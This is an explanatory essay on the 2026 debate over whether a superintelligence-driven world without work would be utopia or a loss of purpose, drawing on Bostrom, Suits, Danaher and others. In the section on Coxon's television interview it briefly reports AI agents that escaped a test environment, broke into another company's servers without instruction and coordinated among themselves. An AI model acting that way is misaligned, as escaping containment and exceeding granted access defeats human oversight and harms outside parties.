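# Would a world of abundance without work be a utopia or a loss of purpose? The dispute over building superintelligence or pausing

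## What is promised, and how the dispute began

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field, including science, strategy and social skill. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the people working on it expect that a superintelligence that does what its makers intend will make everyone rich and human work unnecessary. For years the public argument over AI was mainly about whether such a machine would instead escape control and kill people. During 2026 a second argument developed, about what happens if superintelligence works as intended. Some people think a world of plenty that doesn't need their labour would be the best thing that could happen to humanity, while others think it would be a comfortable kind of defeat. Those who see it as a defeat disagree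 about whether to stop the companies, slow them down or ask them to aim for a better future.

### The promise and its terms

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects a change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked people to imagine decades in which housing, education, food and clothing all halve in price every two years. The journalist Patrick McGee quotes both men in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots* and thinks most readers will find this fanciful, with good reason. Taken literally, Altman's picture means that prices would halve ten times in twenty years, falling about a thousandfold, so a $400,000 house would sell for roughly $390. That is surely wrong for housing, because houses stand on land, which can't be manufactured, but it does give an idea of the scale on which these people think.

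Eurasia Review's *Humans Would Have To Adapt To A World Of Abundance* sets out the usual reasoning. Machines that need no sleep, breaks or pensions raise output enormously while the cost of labour falls toward zero, and prices fall too. The machines also take large numbers of jobs, so governments or the companies themselves have to pay people an income, or society breaks down. The industry calls this universal high income, meaning that everyone receives enough from the proceeds of automated production to live well. Some figures approach a million dollars per person per year by 2040. Prices drop when supply soars, but the payments depend on a decision by someone with the power to make them.

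Writers use several terms with different meanings for the promised world. In a post-scarcity world, basic and most material goods are so cheap that nobody has to go without them. In a post-work world, nobody needs a job to live because machines do the paid work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where his term "post-instrumental" describes a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort, including unpaid tasks such as learning or raising children.

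In a post-work world, a man with a nine-year-old daughter would have no job, and the universal high income would cover the house and the food. But his daughter and his own father would still depend on him. On an ordinary Tuesday, he might sit down with his daughter after breakfast because she can't make sense of fractions and would go on getting them wrong without his help. In the afternoon he might visit his father, who muddles his pills.

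In a post-instrumental world, a machine tutor would teach his daughter fractions better than he can. It would never tire, and it would find the exact step where she goes wrong, so each hour he spent teaching her would leave her slightly worse at arithmetic than an hour with the machine. A machine would handle the pills too, or medicine would have made them unnecessary. He could still do all of it, and his daughter may well prefer him, but he couldn't tell himself that she needs him to learn fractions. Bostrom adds that human nature itself would become malleable. That would remove another reason for effort, since a treatment might make a person as fit as running does, or as good at the piano as practice does.

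People who talk about "life without work" often mean only the first of those Tuesdays. Retired people and heirs to fortunes already live something like it, but nobody has lived the second.

### Keynes's forecast

The idea that work might run out is much older than AI. Precariat Musings' *A rosy vision of how the AI revolution plays out* is one of many pieces that start the story with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930) that people would be working 15 hours a week within a century. He also expected living standards in rich countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold over that time. Incomes grew about as much as he predicted, and sooner, but full-time workers in those countries still work more than twice the hours he expected.

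The common explanation is that people used most of the gain to buy more goods rather than to work less. They wanted things that Keynes's generation had never heard of. They also wanted positional goods, such as rank or the best view, whose value depends on others having less of them, and growth can't make those plentiful. The gains were also uneven, so many people could not have afforded a 15-hour week even if an employer had offered one.

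Keynes was wrong about how much people would choose to work, but that doesn't show that the present forecast of a workless future is wrong too, because it is mostly about whether people will have that choice. Keynes's workers could keep selling their hours because employers still wanted to buy them. If a machine does every job better and for less, a person's wish for a higher income won't create a job.

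It also forecasts change within years, while his forecast looked two generations ahead. The columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times essay on surrendering control to machines, gives two examples of what AI could do by the autumn of 2026. In the first, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts at once, with solutions to nearly 400 hard mathematical problems. AI took an afternoon to solve two that were central to the field of Klein's father, a mathematician who had thought them completely out of reach. In the second, physicists gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a specialist. The best system solved 98 percent of them for under three dollars apiece, and some of the mistakes the physicists first attributed to it turned out to be their own. A superintelligence would need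 to outperform specialists by that kind of margin in everything else too, but that no longer looks generations away.

### From *Deep Utopia* to a resignation

Bostrom made his name with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI might go wrong. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes instead that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. They then live in what he calls a "solved world", where the remaining problem is what to live for. In October of the same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024), described in *Machines of Loving Grace* what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI. He was a little embarrassed to do so, because he thought AI companies that dwell on the benefits can come off as propagandists, and he disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

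In 2025 the more prominent argument was still about extinction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave it a slogan with the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for a scenario about a badly controlled race to superintelligence, published "Plan A", a year-by-year account of the best course it could devise. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, complained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". Plan A relies on a joint regulatory regime with China and delays superintelligence until 2040, but it does not save jobs. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, who finds the numbers absurd, reports in *FP! Week In Review #41* that the scenario has the economy doubling every year on average for much of the 2030s while employment drops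 to 12 percent. Even under this plan for delay, there would be very little work years before superintelligence arrives.

The dispute reached the wider public through Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reports that he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, two months before his shares there would have vested, and that he still holds a stake in OpenAI. In posts quoted in the historian Nils Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Coxon accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two Anthropic employees backed him publicly, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of human extinction within a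 decade above ten percent. By September 10, dozens of politicians were calling for new safety rules, according to the journalist Derek Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026).

### Coxon and Stewart

On October 5, Jon Stewart interviewed Coxon on the American news satire programme *The Daily Show*. Yve Style reports in *Jon Stewart Questions the Rush Towards AI Development* that, in his monologue earlier that evening, Stewart attacked the industry's talk of "universal high income" and said that AI might cure diseases one day, but for now "it's mostly murder, surveillance, and surge pricing for the McRib".

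Much of the interview was about danger. Stewart asked Coxon when he had first seen it in his own work. Coxon named an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to. *'More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (Austin, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the agents "worked together of their own accord". He had also seen internal forecasts for models due early in 2027. According to his account in RadarOnline, people at Anthropic ask whether the model they train a year from now will be capable enough to take over the world, and they tentatively answer that it probably won't be.

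Stewart also joked about the future utopia that the makers of AI promise. Coxon interrupted to say that he actually believed in it. Stewart had been talking about jobs, and Coxon said he thought there would be none at all. He described the society the builders have in mind, with universal high incomes and no jobs, where the profits of a fully automated economy can go to human beings. Stewart asked whether everyone would then just be acting in some sort of play.

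This is Klein's account, and he adds that he has often heard versions of Coxon's picture from people at AI companies, while most outsiders can't believe that anyone would call it a utopia. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, an English summary of Klein's essay, recasts Stewart's objection as a question about what sense of personal significance people would have left. By the end of the interview, Stewart called himself "dumbstruck" by the danger and by how few insiders had spoken up ("Ten of you? Fifteen?"), but the utopia stood out more to at least one viewer. Memphis Magazine's *Anti-Artificial* calls the interview the most horrifying conversation its columnist had ever witnessed, and mentions a world with zero occupations for human beings first and extinction later in the same sentence.

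Coxon's position is consistent. He fears that the machines won't do what their makers intend, but he likes what he thinks will follow if they do. Stewart's remark about the play is an objection to that outcome itself, so safety research would not answer it.

Essays on the objection appeared in the weeks that followed, including Klein's and one by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper's title, *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's. She wrote that futurists offer a world in which output grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold and there is "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". On November 21 the commentator Richard Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", replied that she had annoyed him.

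Critics meanwhile suspected the companies of wanting "handover", which means letting AI systems make society's important decisions, by plan or by drift. They called accepting it "handoverism". After the news site Axios linked such a view to Anthropic, Amodei denied it at length and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the denial in *Being Against Handoverism* and believes it matches what Amodei has said all along. He also says that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad.

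### Three questions

By this point people were arguing about whether the promised future would be good, how likely it was, and whether anyone should build towards it, often in the same paragraph. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that he doesn't believe in worldly utopias and that paradise would bore him anyway, because there would be nothing left to do. His objection that paradise would be boring is a value judgment, so it would stand even if his forecast that no utopia will arrive turned out wrong.

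The first doubt is whether superintelligence itself is likely. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and that any mind is good at some problems, bad at others, and limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass us. The results in mathematics and physics support Alexander's view that AI will keep getting more intelligent, though Pinker's point about experiment may still affect how fast this happens.

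Others accept that the machines may come but doubt that work will end. Pethokoukis (2026) answers the question in his title, *The end of work?*, with "Not yet—maybe not ever". Klein is also sceptical, arguing that people are very good at finding occupations and that nobody in the farming past could have guessed that making podcasts would be a full-time job. The writer Tomas Pueyo, in *AI*, expects people to keep paying other people for art, massages and companionship, much as they watch human racing drivers although, he says, robots drive better. He may well be right, but his world is still post-work as defined above, because nobody in it needs the job. Stewart's question about the play applies equally to people who give massages to top up an ample income.

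Whether to build superintelligence depends on the other two answers and on what would happen if it weren't built. Coxon likes the promised future but calls the race towards it a gamble. Piper dislikes the future that futurists describe and wants to use powerful AI to reach a better one. Alexander and Mowshowitz both support a global pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay, by agreement or law, in developing more capable AI. They disagree over whether a single company or country should stop while its rivals carry on, as Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* shows.

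A crude calculation shows how the risk worth taking depends on how good the promised future would be. Score extinction as 0, the present world as 1 and the promised future as U, and let p be the chance that building superintelligence ends in extinction. Building is then better than keeping the present world only if (1 − p) × U is greater than 1, that is, if p is less than 1 − 1/U. Someone who thinks the promised future would be ten times as good as the present could accept any risk below 90 percent. Someone who thinks it would be only a tenth better could not accept even 10 percent, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, and someone who thinks it would be no better should accept no risk. Hardly anybody would really accept a risk close to 90 percent, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the arithmetic. The calculation also leaves out what rivals would do in the meantime and whether waiting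 would lower p.

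## The case that life without work would be good

Defenders of this future usually start with the suffering it would end. Bostrom told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in *The path to utopia* (2024), that getting rid of everything bad in human and animal life might be reason enough to want it. *Deep Utopia* says little about this because it is the easy part, but it may be the defenders' best argument. The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks that would be enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer by 95 percent or more and perhaps double the human lifespan. For poor countries, he describes a dream scenario of 20 percent annual growth, which would raise incomes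 about sixfold in a decade.

Someone could want all of that and still want people to have jobs. A defender who also welcomes the end of work has to think that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, as the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher does. According to New Books Network's *John Danaher, "Automation and Utopia"*, his *Automation and Utopia* (2019) starts from the prospect that technology will make nearly all human labour obsolete. He argues that people should be glad to lose their jobs, because an employer controls most of a worker's day and can often end the arrangement at will. Work also takes up the hours around it through commuting, preparation and worry, and for many people it has become less secure. Nobody can escape these conditions alone, because a person who refuses them has no income. A trade unionist could reply that better jobs would solve most of these problems,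 so Danaher's case depends heavily on his further claim that the faults go too deep for reform to remove.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Most of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about purpose. The book is based on a distinction between two problems, which the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains in his November 2024 review. People in a post-work world face "shallow redundancy", which Bostrom regards as fairly superficial, while people in a post-instrumental world face "deep redundancy".

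The writer Calum Chace lists shopping, gardening, exercise and collecting antiques among the pastimes that would start to feel pointless under deep redundancy. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and brain editing that directly implants a language or a skill.

Brain editing is probably much further off than the end of jobs. Bostrom told Johnathan Bi why in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025). A machine would have to read the current state of millions to trillions of connections between brain cells and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out how to add new knowledge without spoiling the old or changing the person's character, and physically alter each connection. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, and that until then the best way to learn something will be to study it. People might therefore live under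 shallow redundancy for some time before facing deep redundancy.

Even shallow redundancy might leave some jobs. Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians, whose customers or voters may insist on a human even when a machine would do equally well. Chace adds that if customers only want someone conscious, a conscious machine could take those jobs too.

For everyone else, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture. Instead of preparing for jobs, people would grow up learning to enjoy literature, sport, nature, food, games and conversation, and to take spiritual life seriously. A girl might learn at school to cook and argue well because she will have sixty years of free time. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical precedents. But we can't tell from those precedents how whole populations would respond. The proposal also works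 only for shallow redundancy, because the girl would have less reason to practise cooking if a treatment could make her just as good the same day.

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People get up because they have rent to pay and teeth to brush. He asks whether anything would give their lives structure if nothing needed doing, or whether they would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

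### Bostrom's five defences

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility. He starts with pleasure and adds other goods for people who want more.

Bostrom asks people not to sneer at pleasure, by which he means something very different from the squalid kind they associate with drugs. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, imagines walking through the woods at sunrise with all the joy a parent feels at the birth of a first child, then feeling a quite different mixture of joys in the afternoon. Bostrom admits that raw pleasure is intellectually trite, but he suspects it might turn out to be the single most important item. He also thinks people who look down on it could easily change their minds after trying it. They probably would, but people who try heroin change their minds too, so this would be weak evidence that such a life is good.

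The second defence is the texture of experience, meaning what a person takes pleasure in. A woman might enjoy understanding a proof, or looking at a painting with the judgment of a great critic, which a treatment could give her. In some traditional ideas of heaven, the soul is similarly happy because it contemplates God. Bostrom isn't sure whether she could run out of things to contemplate, but he points out that humbler pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated. She might have nothing left to learn from Shakespeare after a few decades, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier.

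However, a life can be boring even if the person living it never feels bored. Chace cites Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his own brain so that carving furniture legs thrills him. He has carved a vast number of them, and each one still delights him. Technology could stop people from feeling bored in this way, but hardly anyone would want Peer's life.

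So far the woman has only been a spectator. Bostrom next adds activities that people do for their own sake, such as dancing or swimming in a lake. A machine that swam faster would be no use to her, because she isn't trying to get the swimming done. But people do few things purely for their own sake. A gardener enjoys digging, but he also wants the beans, and he might dig with less enthusiasm if he knew nobody would eat them.

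Artificial purpose is meant to bring the aim back. It is a goal someone adopts for the sake of the activity it makes possible, such as getting a golf ball into 18 holes. The goal has to include the restriction on method, because otherwise a golfer could carry the ball round the course and drop it in. People in utopia would likewise aim to reach the top of Everest on foot, without having a machine take them there. Alexander notes that climbers can already hire a helicopter to the summit, and everybody knows it wouldn't count. Bostrom accepts that some people will still call such purposes fake, since nobody needs the ball to be in the hole.

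For those people he turns to social and cultural ties. Suppose Ben wants Anna to do something herself, and Anna cares about him and wants him to have what he wants. Anna then has a real purpose that she can't hand to a machine, because Ben wouldn't get what he wants if a machine did it. Greenberg offered the example of a wedding speech. A friend who asks for one would be disappointed to learn that a machine had written it, however good it was. Handmade gifts are similar, and so are religious rituals and family traditions, which people can't keep up by having robots perform them.

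Alexander finds part of this "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber can make a positive difference by preventing the sadness. He is right about the pledge, which exists only to create a need. The wedding speech seems ordinary by comparison, because the friend's wish already existed.

Parenting is a harder case. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* supposes a machine nanny that is better for the child in every way, and if one existed, the trouble with teaching fractions would spread to all of what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting." Bostrom answered Bi that replacing a parent with a superior machine would end a relationship between two particular people, which would be a loss even if the machine looked identical and nobody ever noticed. That gives the man with the nine-year-old daughter a good reason to spend the morning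 with her, but less reason to spend it on fractions unless she wants to learn them from him. Chace adds that raising children would take up only a small part of a very long life.

These ties also depend on people continuing to want each other's company. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still prefers talking to him about her problems but has other friends who would rather talk to an AI. Bostrom wondered whether the preference for human company might be a hang-up of the generation that grew up with nothing else, and he didn't insist that preferring an AI would be bad.

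He also thinks that pain and injustice hide subtler reasons for action, which he calls quiet values, just as the sun hides the stars during the day. With the urgent problems gone, people might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. The idea is appealing, but he can't say much about these values because he thinks they are still mostly hidden.

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never weighs these goods against what people would lose. According to Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom concedes that people in deep utopia would fail this test. He replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and he constructs a theory of meaning on which that can be enough.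 Hammerton accepts that the theory is plausible, but Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals or say how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the promised future is ten times as good as the present or slightly worse.

### Games in utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits worked out the idea behind artificial purpose decades earlier, in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ants stored food. As he starves, he defends his way of life to his disciples, and his defence depends on a definition of games. In Suits's short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

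The full definition of a game has four parts, which a footrace illustrates. The first is a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line before the others do. The second is the permitted means, here running round the track. The third is a set of rules that forbid more efficient means, such as cutting across the grass in the middle. The fourth is the runners' attitude, since they accept the rules just because the rules make the race possible. A commuter running for a train lacks this attitude and would happily cut across the grass to arrive in time.

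Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines produce any object on a telepathic command. Nobody is ill or lonely, and science has no open questions. Moral action has largely disappeared too, because there are no wrongs to put right. One man still wants to build a house with his own hands, and another wants to discover a scientific truth without looking it up. Each chooses a less efficient way to get something he could have at once, because he values the activity, so by Suits's definition each is playing a game. The proposal therefore covers much more than games like golf, since carpentry and physics could both return as games, with all their difficulty.

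Suits saw the main objection himself. Towards the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people learn that their supposedly useful occupations have been games all along, and they decide their lives are not worth living. He fears that most people need to believe they are doing something useful. The definition shows that difficult activity could survive in utopia, but not that people would be content with it once they knew it was a game.

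Danaher welcomes the end of jobs, but he is uneasy about machines that also take over scientific discovery and solve moral problems, since they would cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He uses Suits's argument to answer this worry. People might try to keep up by merging with machines, which he calls the cyborg utopia, but he prefers a "virtual utopia". It is virtual in the sense that people pursue demanding activities while knowing that little of importance depends on the result, and it need not involve headsets.

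On his account a good game still offers achievement, because someone has to train for years to play it well. Playing it can also develop courage, fairness and friendship. A surgeon's skill also makes patients better, a further value that a player's skill lacks and that Danaher's utopians would have to do without. Still, it would be perverse to keep people ill so that surgeons could keep curing them.

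Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands what makes a great weightlifter. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly what he would lift in two years, the winner among well-matched lifters would be whoever missed fewer sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. Organisers could write rules against this, but Alexander expects that most of the competition would then be over the rules. His objection is a good one against sport as a contest, but it applies less to the thousands of people who run a marathon each year with no chance of winning and a fair idea of their finishing time.

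### Keeping some of the difficulty

Yudkowsky, now better known for warning about extinction, wrote a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on "fun theory", the study of how much worthwhile activity a good future could contain and whether people would ever run out of it. He observes that making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and he thinks the same is true of a life. In his view, a good future would replace dull, repetitive work with better challenges.

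The challenges would have to keep changing, because a person who has learned to solve a puzzle gets little from solving it a thousand more times. Yudkowsky treats Egan's happy carver as a warning against such repetition. His remedy is for minds to grow more capable, so they can take on problems they couldn't solve before. There are far more hard problems than simple ones, so people who improved at a reasonable pace could keep learning for an extremely long time.

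Yudkowsky also questions whether a good superintelligence would do everything for everyone. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, people live in great comfort alongside machine Minds that outclass them at everything important. Yudkowsky objects that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He would prefer a superintelligence that improved the background rules of the world, somewhat like changing the laws of nature, and then left people to live by their own efforts. A man in that world would still have to teach his daughter fractions, because no machine would be available to do it for him.

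Withholding some help prevents deep redundancy, but somebody has to decide which help to withhold. Hardly anyone would withhold a cure for leukaemia to give doctors a challenge. Withholding help with fractions seems easier to justify, but a child who struggles with them may ask why they can't have it.

Bostrom raises a voluntary version of the same idea in passing, and Alexander likes it more than anything else in the book. People could enter zones where utopia has been suspended. A climber who fell there would die, because no machine would rescue him. Alexander asks what should happen if the fallen climber changes his mind and calls for help. Perhaps he could agree on a safe word beforehand, but some climbers would want a zone without one, and someone would have to decide whether to allow it. Alexander notes that abundance wouldn't settle this political question, so politics might remain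 a source of purpose.

He takes the idea so far that the defence of utopia consists largely of ways to leave it. His examples include farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails, and simulations in which someone lives as Napoleon for a century with no memory of any other life.

### What people in the industry say about meaning

The heads of AI companies have said less about purpose than philosophers have, and they tend to worry about it less. Amodei thinks it is probably a mistake to believe that a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that somebody else is quicker. He thinks people could still spend years on a very difficult project, and that meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than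 economic labour.

That is a good answer to someone who worries about being outclassed, but a weaker one to someone who worries about not being needed. An average nurse is less skilled than many others, but her patients still need her. Amodei does acknowledge that people today can contribute even where others are better. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has replied to such optimists that a real loss would remain.

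In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them. But a brand consultant today, whose job would baffle the farmer, has a client who pays her because a machine can't do the same work more cheaply. Altman's comparison doesn't tell us whether her work would still feel important to her if a machine could.

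The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Kokotajlo said a very common idea in the industry is that superintelligences will run everything while humans "sip margaritas" and enjoy the wealth that robots create. Douthat asked what he would tell his children their adult lives were for. Wisdom of Crowds quotes his reply that people would do things rather like video games, for fun, and that he would still try to teach his children wisdom and virtue because those are good in themselves. He warned that he hadn't thought about it much, and then asked Douthat what the purpose of humanity is now.

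Practising virtue is a better use of a life without work than drinking margaritas, but several virtues seem to need trouble. Generosity is easiest to recognise when the other person lacks something, and courage when there is danger, which is why Suits thought there would be so little room for moral action in utopia. On Danaher's view, Kokotajlo's children could still learn courage and fairness from games.

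Bostrom, who has modelled how soon it would be best to build superintelligence, calls himself a "fretful optimist" in remarks that Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes. His more recent defence of life without work uses everyday examples. On the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, in a passage that The AI Philosopher quotes, he pointed out that many people already live without working. Young children play with their friends and invent things, and they seem to have a good life. Retired people with enough money and perfect health travel, see their grandchildren and play golf. How retired people actually fare is an empirical question, but the comparison shows that most of us don't regard every life without a job as wasted. Both groups still live among people who work, however, and neither is deeply redundant, since a child has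 to learn to read and a grandmother may be the only person free to collect her grandson from school.

### Mistaken feelings and changing values

Alexander raises a problem that would remain even if everyone in utopia were satisfied. The technology that produces bliss could also produce a sense of meaning, as some drugs and mystical visions already do. People would then feel that their lives were significant, but they might be wrong.

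Whether they could be wrong depends on what meaning is. If a life is meaningful whenever the person living it finds it so, they cannot be wrong, but then Peer's life of carving is as meaningful as any other. Most people would rather say that a person can be mistaken about whether their life is meaningful. In that case the defenders should give up on injecting a sense of meaning and rely on the other goods they describe. A man whom a machine has made to feel that his cup of tea is saving the world has a false belief, while a woman moved by a proof she understands does not, and neither does a man who enjoys the company of a real friend.

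Alexander also thinks critics may be asking too much. Most people today aren't transforming society or making a unique contribution to it. They are just getting by, and they could keep doing that in utopia while feeling much better.

The economist Robin Hanson raises two different objections in his review at Overcoming Bias. He finds it unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. Bostrom simply assumes we would, which is legitimate if the question is whether success would be desirable. Hanson's second objection applies even on that assumption. He thinks Bostrom has asked what would satisfy people much like himself, academics in rich Western countries, and has little to offer those who care about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, or the people of that future, whose values will be different again.

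A reviewer of Bostrom on the blog Bayesian Investor develops a similar thought more hopefully. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer is puzzled that Bostrom mentions this only briefly, because it looks stronger than his main arguments. Someone who lived for millions of years might well stop wanting a purpose. If the desire for purpose is partly a habit we learned under scarcity, losing it could be a relief. But Peer also solved his problem by changing what he wanted, so a defender of this view needs a way to distinguish a person who has outgrown a desire through reflection from one who has had it removed. The difference may be whether the person would have endorsed the change beforehand.

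### Taking without giving

The AI Philosopher responds that Bostrom's comparison describes a society of freeloaders. The writer scrounged lunches from his friends as a schoolboy, but learned better in a college fraternity, where each new member had to wash dishes and clean bathrooms. Children can play all day because adults work to support them and expect them to take a turn later, and retired people have already taken theirs. Adults in an automated world, however, would consume throughout their lives without contributing anything.

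Freeloading is normally wrong because it leaves someone else with the work. If one recruit stayed in bed, the others had more dishes to wash. If machines do all the work and no person has to work harder as a result, it is hard to say whom the idle are cheating. But this argument depends on the machines feeling nothing. Bostrom thinks some of them might be conscious, and if so, living off their labour could be much worse than freeloading on other people.

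The same writer also argues that only the things we earn have value in life. He gives the example of cheat codes in video games, which remove the difficulty and soon spoil the fun. His claim is too strong, since nobody earns a sunset or their parents' love. The example also supports the other side. A child who turns off the cheat codes and plays properly has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, just as Suits said people in utopia would, and enjoys the game even though nobody needs it to be won.

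The remaining objection is that people want to be useful, and Bostrom doesn't deny that this wish would be harder to satisfy. In Watson's French-language interview *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années»*, he says that many people base their self-esteem on providing for a family or having a skill that society can use, and that if AI surpasses us in every field, we will no longer be able to contribute in those ways. People could still give one another their time and attention, which a machine can't give on their behalf, but this would comfort only those whose time and attention someone else wants.

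## The case that it would take away purpose

People who fear that a world without work would take away purpose fear different losses. A nurse might miss having patients who need her, and a mathematician might lose interest in a proof that a machine could produce on request. Other critics expect that people with nothing they have to do would become petty or fill their days with entertainment they don't think much of themselves. A reply that reassures the nurse may not address the other worries, some of which have little to do with jobs.

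### Work as a good in itself

The conservative case in Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter* starts from two passages in Genesis. In the first, God puts human beings in the garden of Eden "to work it and take care of it". A chapter later, after they disobey him, he drives them out and condemns them to painful toil. A reader who starts from the curse will see work as something people do to stay alive and will be glad if a machine can do it for them, while one who starts from the garden will think God meant people to work even where nothing forces them to.

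Economists usually model work only as a way to trade leisure for consumption. In the textbook formula U = f(C, L), a person's utility U depends on her consumption C and her leisure L, and work has no term of its own. Under this formula, someone who already had everything she wanted to consume would do best not to work at all. If work is also good in itself, the formula needs a term for it, as in U = f(C, L, W), and she could then do best by working some hours even if the pay were no use to her.

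The conservatives' reason for adding the term comes from Plato, who divided goods into those worth having for themselves, such as harmless pleasures, those worth having only for their results, such as surgery, and those worth having for both reasons, such as sight and knowledge. The Commonplace essay puts work in the last group, using the philosopher Jeffrey Hanson's example of a carpenter who applies her knowledge of what wood can bear and how to cut and join it to make something another person needs. The essay also quotes the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who thinks the desire to be useful is so basic that a society with no practical need for work "would be hell".

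Hardly any of this concerns employment. Nobody paid Adam to look after the garden, and a carpenter with a universal high income could still know wood. She might know it better, since she could spend a month on one chair. So the argument gives little reason to fear a post-work world if people would take up carpentry without needing the money, though many might not. It is a stronger objection to a post-instrumental world, where the carpenter would still know wood but no customer would need her chairs.

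Commonplace counts Karl Marx among those who see work as something to escape, and he did expect machines to emancipate labour. But Jacobin's *Marx Believed Meaningful Work Was Central to the Good Life* (2026), an interview with the Marx scholar Jan Kandiyali, presents him as also believing that people can't flourish without recognition for what they contribute. This objection to a world without work is harder to answer with hobbies, because someone who makes a chair that nobody needs hasn't contributed much.

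### Discovery and service

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, who teaches philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin, describes having fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone might lose their job. He wants to know whether the dread is a sign that something valuable would be lost, and it makes no difference to him whether the machines arrive in two years or two hundred.

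He starts with discovery. As a boy he admired Roald Amundsen, who reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag and died on the way back. Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen, or the first to prove a theorem that someone else has already proved. If machines solve every open problem before we do, nobody will be able to lead a life of discovery. And if discovery is valuable in its own right, nothing could make up for that loss.

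Lederman ends up denying that being the first to discover something is valuable in itself. He imagines learning that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming did. We wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those patients. So a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the joy of making it, the understanding or the cure.

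The example shows less than he wants it to. Fleming knew nothing of the alien, so he still had to find penicillin for himself, and his patients still needed him to. A mathematician in a solved world would know that she could just read the proof. She would not be the first to find it, and her effort would no longer determine whether anyone else came to understand the theorem. Mathematicians and chess players have begun to face the practical question of whether working things out themselves is still worthwhile. A machine that finds a drug sooner is better for everyone waiting for it, so this complaint can only be about what the researchers lose.

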